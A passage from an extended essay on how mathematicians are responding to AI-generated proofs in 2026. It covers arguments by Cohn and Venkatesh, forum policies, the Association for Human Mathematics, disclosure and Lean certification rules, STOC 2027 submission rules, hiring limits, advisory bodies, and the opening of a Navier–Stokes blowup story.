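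Cohn also describes open problems as invitations. People who solve a problem from someone else's list have benefited from that person's guidance, and in return they explain the solution to others and, when they can, pose new problems. Maryna Viazovska won her Fields Medal for solving a problem that Cohn had worked on for years. He calls this a net win even for himself, because her solution opened up work he could contribute to. When an AI solves a problem and nobody explains the proof, the problem is no longer open and other mathematicians gain much less from the solution.

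The first premise is too strong as a general rule, since an engineer can rely on a proven bound without following the proof. The probabilist Hugo Duminil-Copin shares some of Cohn's concern, and asks in *Care for a little more AI?* (2026) whether mathematicians should welcome so many AI proofs. But he thinks it would be absurd to deny that problems with urgent applications will benefit from AI. AI has already become better at citing, and the fourth premise will become weaker if it also gets better at explaining.

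The premise about passive learning should last longest, because it is about people. People need to solve problems for themselves, but most of these problems don't have to be open. Students learn from problem sets, one of Cohn's examples, even though their teachers know all the answers. Doctoral training is the main exception, because future researchers have to practise on questions that nobody can answer yet. Cohn's argument is therefore a good reason to protect training and to expect anyone who publishes an AI proof to explain it, but a much weaker reason to keep AI out of research altogether.

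### Venkatesh on concepts made for people

Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medalist, is more concerned with what mathematics would consist of. His *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* starts from the idea that mathematicians choose concepts that suit human memory and intuition. A machine has different limits, so there is no particular reason for it to use the same concepts.

One of his examples is the group, a basic structure in algebra with a multiplication and inverses. In the early 1900s American mathematicians looked for different short lists of rules that define it, usually with three to five rules. This work had faded by about 1930, but computers revived it. A program called OTTER proved that a single rule is enough:

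x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

It is easy to check that every group obeys this rule, but hard to show that anything obeying it is a group. OTTER's proof takes about thirty lines, and even a mathematician struggles to see how one line leads to the next. Venkatesh says he could never use this definition in his course.

His other example is a competition problem that Google DeepMind's program AlphaProof solved. It asks for all positive whole numbers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n. Venkatesh's habit is to look at remainders after division by one prime number at a time, because most of school algebra still works there. AlphaProof went straight to remainders after division by m = ab + 1, which is usually not prime, and Venkatesh doesn't know why. The rest can be short:

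- Neither a nor b shares a factor with m, so there is a number N such that aᴺ and bᴺ both leave remainder 1. The same is true of every multiple of N.
- If n + 1 is a multiple of N, then a(aⁿ + b) = aⁿ⁺¹ + ab has the same remainder as 1 − 1 = 0. So m divides aⁿ + b and, by the same reasoning, bⁿ + a.
- The greatest common divisor doesn't change for large n, so m divides both numbers for every large n.
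- If n is a large multiple of N, then aⁿ + b has the same remainder as 1 + b. So ab + 1 divides b + 1, which is possible only if a = 1. By symmetry, b = 1.

This example is less worrying than the first, because a student could learn the trick. Venkatesh says a trained number theorist can move between the two approaches without much difficulty. OTTER also differs from today's language models, which learn from human textbooks and so pick up human concepts. Machines may drift further from those concepts if companies train them more on whether Lean accepts a proof and less on human writing.

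Venkatesh says mathematicians will have to renegotiate what mathematics is, among themselves and with society. He compares mathematical concepts to a natural language, which adapts to the people who use it. If he is right, human concepts could fall out of use once people stop doing mathematics with them, which would be a reason to keep some areas for people. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, argue that people should sustain human mathematical traditions for later generations even if mathematics no longer needs people in order to progress. Better AI can't refute that argument, but only people who already value the tradition will find it persuasive.

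### MathOverflow and the Erdős forum

Some areas already restrict AI. Under MathOverflow's *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, moderators are likely to delete a post if they decide AI produced its mathematics. The author also loses any reputation points the post earned, and repeat offenders risk suspension. People may use AI to translate a post or tidy its grammar if they disclose it.

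One reason for the policy is that AI can't consistently answer questions that experts find hard, which is less true than it used to be. Another is that people who ask questions there probably have the same AI tools as everyone else and want to hear from an expert. The second reason still holds if AI improves.

Tao contrasts MathOverflow with the more permissive Erdős problems forum, which gets far more help from AI but is also congested. Progress there levelled off after the winter's rush of solutions, because several models and people had already looked at all the easy problems. It picked up again in the spring, partly because OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

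The two policies probably aren't the only cause of this difference. The Erdős site is a public list of open problems, and solving one brings some fame, so it would attract people with AI models under almost any rules. A question on MathOverflow often comes from one person who is stuck. A better test would be to compare the months before and after one of the sites changed its policy.

A restriction also doesn't stop people from generating proofs with AI, and they may post them elsewhere. Marco Trombetti of the University of Naples has built a separate site for these proofs. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) proposes that mathematicians use it to openly examine, correct and attribute AI-generated results. This would keep the proofs off forums meant for people, but the site would still need experts willing to read them.

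Someone also has to keep AI out of the areas reserved for people. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, cites estimates that AI generates only about 5 percent of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia, but as much as 40 percent on LinkedIn. She partly credits volunteer moderators for the difference. Gilbert, who moderates a history forum, calls the job grueling, and refereeing a proof takes much longer than deleting a post.

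### The Association for Human Mathematics

Some mathematicians want to go much further. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), Max Weinreich argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics. After he circulated the essay that summer, about 150 mathematicians emailed him, and their response led to the founding of the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) in September. According to AHM's *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026), its main goal is to protect mathematics and mathematicians from AI companies. It has working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies.

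Membership is free and public, and open to researchers from graduate students upward. According to AHM's *Members*, all members commit not to work with commercial AI companies and not to publish AI-generated mathematical text, including referee reports and lecture notes. Those who also join the "AI-free caucus" promise not to use AI in their research. On 21 October the association had 1,008 members, 654 of them in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). An earlier count was 808 members, with 532 in the caucus, so the caucus has stayed at about two thirds of the membership.

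This leaves about a third of the members free to use AI in research, as long as they do their own writing. Weinreich especially defends writing, because he thinks authors properly understand an argument by writing it up. Hadari and Koberda are much friendlier to AI, but they agree that the work of writing can be part of understanding.

A thousand members is a lot for a six-week-old organization, but the strict position is still a minority one. Weinreich says that by late September, when AHM had about 700 members, 8,000 people had endorsed a statement by Fields medalists criticizing AI companies. The statement didn't require signers to give up AI.

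Weinreich also suggests that mathematicians could call themselves "AI vegetarian" or "AI vegan", depending on how much they abstain. These labels would need careful definitions. Po-Shen Loh of Carnegie Mellon University states at the top of *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026) that he wrote all the prose himself in a plain text editor, then adds that Claude Code designed the page and wrote some of the headings and summaries. Hadari and Koberda ask whether any paper can be fully free of AI's influence now, even if its authors never use a model.

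### What students lose, and what might help

Students have the most to lose if Cohn is right about how people learn. Gireeja Ranade, who teaches electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, describes their mood in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (2026). The day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, a student came to her office hours about it and said, "I really need some therapy." Another no longer felt like trying, since a model could do everything from a prompt. Many undergraduates in her lab used to apply for PhD programmes, but many now prefer to go straight into industry. These are one teacher's impressions, and well-paid jobs in AI could explain the move into industry.

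Ranade thinks mathematics attracted so many students partly because it was a "safe" subject that led to a good job. She compares it to basketball, where nobody can pick out the next Steph Curry in advance, so a country that wants one needs a whole generation of children playing. Similarly, it takes tens of thousands of mathematics students to find a few great mathematicians. If most of those students leave because they see no career in mathematics, there will also be fewer people to referee papers.

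When someone at Stanford asked how teaching should change, Tao said nobody knows yet. He thinks that because AI can now solve almost any homework or exam question, teachers should give less weight to correct answers and more to presentations, projects and discussion. His example is a Harvard class that worked together on a prompt to help an AI pass its final exam. Teams wrote test problems, improved the prompt and judged the results, and the AI scored about 50 percent on an old exam. Tao says the old kind of assessment works only where students have no access to AI, such as in an exam room.

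A presentation with questions tests whether a student understands a proof, even if AI helped prepare it. But at ten minutes per student, a class of 200 would take the teacher more than 33 hours. Ranade is less hopeful than Tao about moving to new skills, because she expects companies to create benchmarks for asking good questions and giving clear explanations, and then train models to do well on those too.

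The best-known experiment on how AI affects students' skill in mathematics supports a middle course between banning AI and allowing it without limits. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) followed nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints written by teachers, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutor version by 127 percent. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as those students.

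So the design of the tool mattered a great deal, and banning AI wasn't the only way to prevent the loss. But the tutor didn't make students better at mathematics, despite their much higher practice scores. The experiment used a 2023 model and school exercises, so it is weak evidence about doctoral students.

### Enforcement and stigma

People can break most of these rules without anyone noticing. In 2023 the company behind Stack Exchange, the network that hosts MathOverflow, barred its moderators from acting against posts just because they seemed AI-generated, according to *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*. arXiv, where mathematicians post papers before refereeing, now threatens a year's suspension for submitting unchecked AI output. But it requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist, according to CERN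 Courier (2026), so people who remove such evidence are unlikely to be suspended.

Software can detect some of the rest. The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site outside mathematics, first asked its users to disclose AI writing. Some disclosed far more than they needed to, and others claimed to have substantially edited posts they had barely touched. Its moderators found a detection program remarkably accurate and decided to try automatic labels. But detectors analyze prose, so they can't catch someone who gets the key idea of a proof from AI and writes it up by hand.

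Rules that reserve parts of mathematics for people are easiest to enforce where people meet in person, as in exams and seminars, and hardest to enforce for open problems. A single person with a good model can solve a reserved problem, and it stays solved even if a moderator deletes the post containing the proof. Mathematicians can then only refuse to reward the solution.

Strict rules might also be unfair to careful users and encourage them to hide what they do. Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité uses AI a lot, and has two or three other models look for mistakes in a promising argument before he reads it critically himself. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) sees no good reason why a machine should be allowed to prove Lemma 3.2 but not Theorem A. He is right that no mathematical principle separates the two, but an arbitrary boundary can still be useful if everyone knows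 where it is, just as a car-free street can be useful without being any different from the next street.

The worry about stigma is more serious. Hadari and Koberda report that one of them gave a journal a quick opinion on a paper whose author had disclosed using AI. He isn't opposed to AI and didn't feel deceived, yet his instinct was to hold the paper to different standards. Authors who expect that reaction have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. A voluntary label for AI-free work avoids some of this stigma, because it doesn't imply that anyone did something wrong. But Weinreich also wants departments to reserve some jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI, and to value AI-free papers more in promotion. This would give people a strong reason to lie about using AI, which a hiring committee can hardly check.

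But without such help, opting out will get harder. Weinreich rejects the idea that everyone will have to use AI to keep up, and points out that mathematicians decide what their field rewards. As a group they do, but a graduate student looking for a job can't change the rewards alone. Americans without cars were in a similar position, because other ways of getting around got worse as more people drove. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, had stopped taking graduate students because, according to Weinreich, he couldn't guarantee them research careers.

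### Chess, and who pays for mathematics

People who expect mathematicians to carry on despite AI usually cite chess, which has thrived since IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. After the Navier–Stokes result, Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved, wrote, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." De Toffoli and Duede partly agree with the advice to keep playing, because the point of a game is largely the process rather than the win. But they think mathematicians who accept the advice concede too much, because mathematics also involves creating concepts, connecting distant fields and educating people, and so was never a game that AI could win.

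Chess also has advantages that mathematics lacks. Spectators want to see one person beat another, and organizers can search the players for phones. Every game starts from the same position, so people can keep playing no matter how many games computers have played, whereas a mathematician can't be the first to solve a problem that AI has already solved.

Weinreich fears that mathematicians who pass AI proofs to another AI for explanation will become messengers, like a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. This guarantees the novice a win and a loss or else two draws, but nobody would admire the win.

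The biggest difference between chess and mathematics is that few people earn a living by playing chess, while universities employ many thousands of mathematicians. Ranade doubts that as many students will choose mathematics if it survives only as something people love.

Funders may see human-only work as an expensive luxury. Weinreich thinks using AI is the greater danger, because he finds it hard to see why anyone should pay a person to prompt a computer. But a government that only wants theorems also has no reason to pay people to prove them more slowly by hand. Loh answers that a profession justifies itself by serving everyone, not just its members, and that people in every field must be able to steer AI. This is a good argument for AI-free training, since the public needs people who can tell whether an AI's mathematics is right and what it is good for. It is a weaker argument for funding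 established mathematicians who simply prefer to work by hand. They would probably have to ask for money as artists do, on the grounds that their work is valuable for its own sake.

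## Common rules for AI-assisted work, and bodies to plan them

Mathematicians who work without AI still submit papers to the same journals and conferences as people who use it, and they apply for the same jobs. Tao's comparison implies that the two groups need common rules, like traffic laws, and the "AI planning" he suggested in March. He has since said much more about the rules than about who should make them.

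### What Tao recommends

In his August essay, Tao doesn't propose a full program. He recommends the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics as a starting point. It grew out of a 2025 workshop in the Dutch city of Leiden and appeared in June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Tao discusses four of its 23 recommendations at length:

- Disclose AI and other tools in a separate section of the paper.
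- Make the paper easy to review, with precise references and, where feasible, a formal proof.
- Keep credit and responsibility with people.
- Look for the sources that made the result possible, and admit it if the search fails.

Under Tao's own, stricter rule, authors should publish a result only if they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper credit to others. He regards a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has verified it. By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was incomplete when Levent Alpöge released it in November. Accepting this doesn't require doubting the theorem, because Tao's rule is only about when to publish.

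He also wants mathematicians to give less prestige to being first and more to exposition, refereeing and the slow work of getting results into textbooks. He would restrict students' use of AI quite tightly.

In October he presented these ideas in a public lecture at Caltech called "Math 2.0". Tao had planned it more than a year earlier as a talk on machine-assisted proof, but changed it a good deal because of recent events. In his slides, he says AI companies put mathematical problems ahead of other uses because anyone can check a proof objectively, the work needs no physical experiment, and there is plenty of good training data. Solving problems used to be a reasonable stand-in for the deeper aims of mathematics, but Tao now thinks pursuing it alone is "actively harmful". In Math 2.0, AI would help sustain the mathematical community and the use of mathematical understanding to guide real-world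 applications. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for the Netherlands, summarize the new priorities as explaining results, exploring what lies around a theorem, building shared formal libraries and collaborating on a much larger scale.

An editor needs rules more specific than those aims to judge a particular paper. Tao's essay contains a useful warning, known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Any rule about AI gives authors a new target, and some will find a way to meet it without serving its purpose.

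### Disclosure

A disclosure of AI use can save referees time by showing them what kind of mistakes to look for. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosures. In his own, he states that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, search for legal precedents, recall forgotten words and help with the bibliography, and that he wrote all the text himself.

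Bill Gasarch and Lance Fortnow, who share a blog on theoretical computer science, raise opposite problems with requiring researchers to disclose AI use. STOC, a leading conference in that field, requires disclosure but apparently doesn't hold AI use against a paper. In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, Gasarch (2026) approves of not penalizing AI use, since nobody then has a reason to lie, but he can't see why STOC collects information that changes nothing. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) expects that once committees use disclosures to judge people, authors will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly.

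Disclosure can still be useful if it changes how referees read a paper but not the standard they apply. The referees for First Proof found that AI solutions often rushed the hardest steps and sometimes borrowed without citing, so a referee who knows that AI wrote a proof can check for those problems first. Gasarch is right that referees should check for them anyway, but they rarely have time to check everything equally well.

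Some people will hide their AI use whatever the rule is. Klowden and Tao observe that many academics regard undisclosed AI writing as close to plagiarism, and that this has led some users to conceal it further. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) proposes putting a statement about AI use in every paper, including those written without AI, so that having one doesn't single anyone out.

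### Certificates and automatic screening

Requiring a Lean certificate before human review would save referees the hours they spend checking steps. The most common way to defeat this requirement, deliberately or not, is to certify the wrong theorem. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries about this more than about bugs in Lean. AGMAI, the advisory group, therefore asks AI companies to supply a "challenge file" with each formal proof. The file states the theorem separately so that a program can confirm that the proof establishes exactly that statement. A person still has to check that the statement is the intended one.

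Klowden and Tao mention a more remote danger, that someone could subtly alter a key definition in a shared library such as Mathlib. Every theorem that uses the definition would then mean something slightly different, and a challenge file that relied on the same definition wouldn't reveal the change.

A strict requirement would also be unfair to fields whose basic concepts nobody has formalized yet. The Leiden Declaration asks for formal proofs only "where feasible and appropriate". AGMAI asks AI companies to formalize as much as possible and, if full formalization would delay a result too long, to state clearly which parts remain unformalized.

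Tao imagines journals using AI to flag papers with inadequate verification, missing citations or incoherent writing, much as they now check for plagiarism. This would protect editors, who see submissions before referees do. Authors could respond by running a similar program and revising until their papers pass.

For mathematical errors, that would be a good outcome. STOC encouraged it for its 2026 edition by letting authors request a review from a Gemini-based tool designed to check mathematical rigor. The organizers didn't pass these reviews to the committee. For writing and citations it is more worrying, because an author can satisfy a filter with text that only looks like a good explanation. Journals would probably do better to screen strictly for errors and let people judge the style.

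### Credit for explaining, and advice on checking

Rewards could make experts willing to do more explaining and refereeing. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss this and other changes. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) says that turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics is an important contribution. It also recommends that papers cite whichever account of a result will help the reader most, even if it isn't the first. This could achieve more than a general appeal for recognition, because citations already help people's careers. It would also reduce the incentive gap, since the person who explains an AI proof could get the citations.

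But people can get AI to write explanations too. In October OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Gasarch reports that Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version and got one. If departments reward explanations by the page, people will use AI to produce more pages. Credit for refereeing has a similar weakness, because a reviewer can produce a plausible report in minutes with AI, and hardly anyone except the editor and the authors sees it.

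Klowden and Tao's advice applies only to the individual author. In terms they borrow from computer security, a "blue team" generates new content and a "red team" tests and verifies it. They consider AI fairly safe on the red team, looking for errors in human work, but would trust it on the blue team only as far as people or programs can check what it produces. Following this advice protects the reliability of the literature, but outsiders can't easily see whether an author has done so. Klowden and Tao admit that a careful user may fall behind less scrupulous rivals.

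The advice also does little about proof abundance. It would allow an AI company to publish any number of correct Lean proofs, because Lean can check them all. Klowden and Tao wrote it mainly to prevent errors, but errors have since become a smaller problem than the number of correct results that nobody has absorbed.

### STOC 2027

STOC is testing several of these rules at once. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier for someone to produce a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or knowing why anyone studies it. The 99 members of the program committee debated the rules at length and voted to adopt them for the June 2027 conference.

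| Rule | Main reason STOC gives | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| At most five submissions per author | The committee needs time to discuss papers properly | Leave co-authors off |
| Named human authors | People should stand behind their work | Find somebody willing to sign |
| Public submissions | Authors will finish their papers first, and reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality | Submit an AI draft that looks finished |
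| A video in which an author explains the paper | Authors should understand what they present | Read out a script written by AI |
| AI allowed for authors and reviewers, with disclosure | AI can help with research, writing and checking | Disclose very little |

In November, the public list showed 1,665 submissions for 2027, roughly double the number in each of the previous two years and above the 1,200 to 1,600 that STOC had expected, despite the new rules. The earlier figure comes from STOC's explanation, which says that "STOC'25 and STOC'26 had ~800". This almost certainly means 800 each, because the low end of the expected range would then be a 50 percent increase, the same growth that SODA, another theory conference, had just experienced.

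The rules may still have had an effect. STOC had warned that there might be many more submissions without them, and submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, had just tripled to 60,000. The November count also came before the videos were due, so it includes papers whose authors may never send one. If every paper needs three readers and the committee members do all the reading, each would have about 50 papers, compared with 24 if there were 800 submissions. Outside reviewers will do some of that reading.

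A limit of five papers per author was unlikely to control the total number of submissions. It affects only people who would otherwise have submitted more, not newcomers who submit one or two. A city that let every driver enter the center five times a day would have the same problem. The limit also doesn't discourage authors from submitting up to five papers, whereas Stockholm charges drivers to enter.

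The limit also encourages authors to leave colleagues off papers. Four people who work together can submit only five papers if they all sign each one, but twenty if each signs five alone. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* points out that the limit may also hurt students whose adviser is very active, since they have to share the adviser's five submissions.

The video is closer to a toll because authors have to make one for every paper. STOC's call for papers asked for 20 to 30 minutes. Committee members don't have to watch every video, which would take between 555 and 833 hours in total, or about six to eight hours per member. They may turn to a video when they suspect that AI wrote a paper its authors don't understand, so the committee spends time mainly on doubtful cases. The rule is sensible, and probably the best of the five.

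Making a video adds little work, though. Another afternoon would hardly matter to someone who used to spend a year on a paper, or to someone who produced five papers with AI in a month. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* predicts that reviewers could easily tell if a speaker was reading an AI script, and that faking the whole video would be too expensive for now. It also raises the concern that reviewers might mark down non-native English speakers. A recording leaves out the questions, which are the harder part of Tao's test. STOC could call a random sample of authors and question them for ten minutes, which would be difficult to fake and take much less time than calling everyone.

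STOC will tell authors its decisions on 1 February 2027. The most useful figures it could publish then are the number of papers without a video and the number whose authors could not explain them. Anyone can already use the public list to count how many authors reached the limit of five. If few did, the limit had almost no effect.

### Three papers per candidate

Hiring committees can discourage extra papers by ignoring them. Fortnow recommends a statement in which a group of theory faculty make two proposals. Committees would consider at most three works from July 2026 onward, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They would also test how well candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain one at a blackboard.

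This goes further than STOC's limit, because a fourth paper no longer helps someone get a job. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that similar rules are common in Europe. German and Dutch funding agencies judge applicants' records on a few attached publications, and the European Research Council considers up to ten. Every hiring committee Huiberts served on asked for three papers, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did.

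Europe's experience shows that such a rule is workable, but most of that experience dates from when three good papers were strong evidence of ability. AI can now help a weak candidate produce three impressive ones, so the second proposal matters more than the first. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) also favor relying less on papers and more on talks, discussion and oral examination. If three mathematicians each spend an hour with twenty candidates, that takes 60 hours of their time. Fortnow suggests that an AI could conduct such an interview, but suspects that departments would feel queasy about it.

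A limit doesn't guarantee careful reading either. When Fortnow chaired a department, candidates uploaded one paper, and he isn't sure someone always read it. Recommendation letters are a weaker substitute for that reading than they were, because many now seem to him to be AI-generated.

The cutoff date also favors older candidates. Someone with ten papers from before July 2026 can present all ten plus three more, while a student who starts now can never present more than three. The date makes some sense, because earlier papers are better evidence of what a person did alone. But committees comparing candidates of different ages will have to adjust for it, and the proposal includes no method for doing so.

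Harvard CMSA's suggestions are more open-ended. Applicants might submit explanatory videos or statements about how they communicate mathematics. For now, departments might accept research statements that leave out future plans, presumably because few people can predict which problems will still be open in two years.

### Planners without powers

A conference can reject a paper and a department can turn down a candidate. The groups that most resemble city planners can do neither.

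| Text or body | Who is behind it | What it asks for | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration, June 2026 | Participants in a workshop in Leiden; endorsed by the International Mathematical Union | Disclosure, attribution and human responsibility, with further advice for organizations, funders and policymakers | Nothing by itself |
| AGMAI, September 2026 | Nine unpaid mathematicians, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton | Responsible release of AI results, and funding to understand them | Nothing; companies make their own decisions |
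| UK Academy report, October 2026 | The Academy for the Mathematical Sciences | Action on education, independent verification, access to AI, research assessment and publication | Nothing by itself |
| Harvard report, October 2026 | 32 mathematicians at a two-day summit | New criteria for credit and hiring, shared libraries and partnerships | Nothing, but departments can adopt parts of it at once |

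The UK report, *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, comes closest to a city plan in its scope. According to the release quoted in Tao's blog post of the same title (Tao, 2026), it sets out action for the near term and the coming years. Its central theme is that, as AI does more of the technical work, human expertise will remain essential, including for choosing promising questions and judging whether AI results are reliable. Few mathematicians would object to that. Planners usually meet resistance over harder questions, such as who should pay and which existing practices should stop.

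OpenAI has already followed the text of the Leiden Declaration without achieving its purpose. On 1 August the company announced solutions to ten open problems. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) credits it with publishing them properly, providing Lean certificates and, in line with the declaration, refusing to claim human authorship. But the manuscript named none of the people who had helped prepare it, so a mathematician with a question had nobody to write to. Declining to call an AI's work human is honest, but under the declaration, a person should also be responsible for that work.

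AGMAI began when OpenAI approached some mathematicians about an external advisory board and they decided to form an independent group instead, according to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that OpenAI hadn't contacted all nine members, that nobody else takes part in their discussions, and that they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public beyond obvious confidentiality requirements. The group is free to criticize companies, but that doesn't oblige any company to act on what it says.

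The group also had to work fast. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, says that a model the company began training on 28 August had already solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The group asked mathematicians for advice, received over 600 replies, and published its recommendations eight days after it launched. The first is that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

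If a company does produce a result this way and somebody fully understands it, AGMAI wants that person to publish it and give talks in the usual way. If nobody does, the company should search the literature for related ideas, have the model write a readable version, and put it in a repository that no AI company controls. It should also release the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. A company that releases many results should say how it chose the problems and how many similar ones it failed to solve. It should then help pay for people to understand the results, and let existing nonprofit institutions decide who gets the money.

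A week later OpenAI released its 372 results. AHM accused it of ignoring AGMAI's central request, while Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, said it had acted on the group's recommendation. Both descriptions are fair, because AGMAI wanted companies to stop testing problems on private models but also to release significant results promptly. OpenAI said roughly how many problems it had tried, but published few summaries of the model's attempts. The writing was worse than the disclosure. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward the unique games conjecture for years, told Aaronson, her husband, that the paper was impossible to read without AI help and that its citations were often irrelevant.

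American city planners had a similar experience in the 1950s, when they drew up plans but highway engineers controlled the money. Mathematicians' plans will probably have the most effect where a journal, conference or department requires people to follow them to get something they want.

### Can volunteers enforce rules?

Many mathematicians doubt that unpaid referees and moderators can enforce any of these rules. They are right about some of them. Nobody can reliably tell whether a disclosure of AI use is complete, and arXiv's penalty for unchecked AI output mostly affects careless authors.

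Other rules take almost no effort to enforce. An office assistant can see that a video is missing, that somebody has submitted a sixth paper, or that a Lean file doesn't compile. Editors should therefore prefer rules that require authors to produce something over rules that require them to admit something. The human-authorship rule falls between these two kinds, because it keeps AI models off the title page but doesn't show that the people listed there understood the paper. ITCS, another theory conference, also allows only people as authors.

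### Insiders and amateurs

The rules may also favor established mathematicians. STOC's own reasoning partly supports this complaint. STOC explained that the field has relied on authors to judge whether their papers are good enough to submit, and that people unfamiliar with its standards can't be expected to do so. Reviewers can also see authors' names again, which STOC had hidden since 2023, so they may give famous authors the benefit of the doubt and reject unknown ones more quickly. Someone who has attended hundreds of expert-level talks will also find it much easier to give one.

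By contrast, as Tao notes, the correctness of a formally verified proof doesn't depend on its author's reputation or diligence. Hiroki Fukui, the psychiatrist, could test his own proof in Lean. A journal that wanted to be fair to amateurs could have a person read any paper that came with a Lean certificate, and ask for the talk only before publication. An amateur who couldn't give the talk could invite an expert to become a coauthor and explain the proof. The amateur would have to share the credit, but the expert would have a reason to help if departments valued that work as the Harvard report proposes.

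### Rules that come too early

Early rules could also preserve the wrong habits. MathOverflow's policy rests partly on AI's weakness at expert questions, a reason that is already out of date. Klowden and Tao think strict regulation of AI at this stage would mostly shut down its better uses, such as scientific research, without eliminating the wasteful or malicious ones. They are writing about society as a whole, but a journal that banned AI would run a similar risk, since honest authors would comply and others would use it without saying so.

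The simplest reply is to make rules temporary. STOC calls its policies experiments and plans to use what it learns in later editions. It has already changed one policy: its call for papers told authors to post their work on arXiv, but STOC later explained that the organizers will post the submissions themselves. A conference can easily make such changes because it starts again every year. Hiring rules deserve more caution because a department may employ the person it hires for thirty years.

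Waiting to set rules is also risky. Los Angeles got its traffic code from a commission headed by a car salesman, and other cities copied it. Tao wants mathematicians to settle their own practices before AI vendors do it for them. If nobody sets rules, journals and conferences will adapt to whoever submits the most papers.

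## Whether mathematicians can set terms for AI companies

City planners can refuse a building permit, but mathematicians can set rules only for their own journals and departments. Companies own the strongest AI systems and choose which problems to give them. Mathematicians' lack of say became clear in September 2026, when one such choice led to a public quarrel over the Navier–Stokes problem.

### The fluid problem

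The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to fluids such as air and water. They treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly in three dimensions to speed up without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call this blowup, or a singularity. A real fluid can't do this, so blowup would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, works against blowup. The Euler equations cover the simpler case of a fluid without viscosity.

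In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million each for solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and six other Millennium Prize Problems. Its official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and proving any one of them is enough. Versions A and B state that a fluid with no outside force never blows up. Versions C and D state that blowup can happen, and they allow a smooth outside force. Someone could therefore solve the prize problem by proving C without showing that a fluid can blow up on its own.

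Most researchers looked for blowup with the help of computer simulations. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa built solutions analytically instead, one layer at a time. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the idea with an abstract equation:

N(u) = f

Here u is the flow, f is the outside force, and N stands for the laws of motion. Start with a well-behaved flow u and add a rapidly oscillating correction v, which requires an extra force g:

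N(u + v) = f + g

If v can be fairly large while g is tiny, the step can be repeated with faster and faster oscillations. In the limit, the flow blows up but the force stays smooth. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had achieved blowup for a version of the Euler equations by 2023, but only with a rough force, because the infinite sum of the layers' smooth forces was not itself smooth.

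### The first week of September

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent about a year extending this method as a personal project, using AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They called the AI's text "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics" and planned to make it readable before releasing it.

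OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company heard a distorted rumor on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. Encouraged by this false rumor and by early results from the model it had been training since late August, OpenAI tried the model on all the open Millennium problems and a few others.

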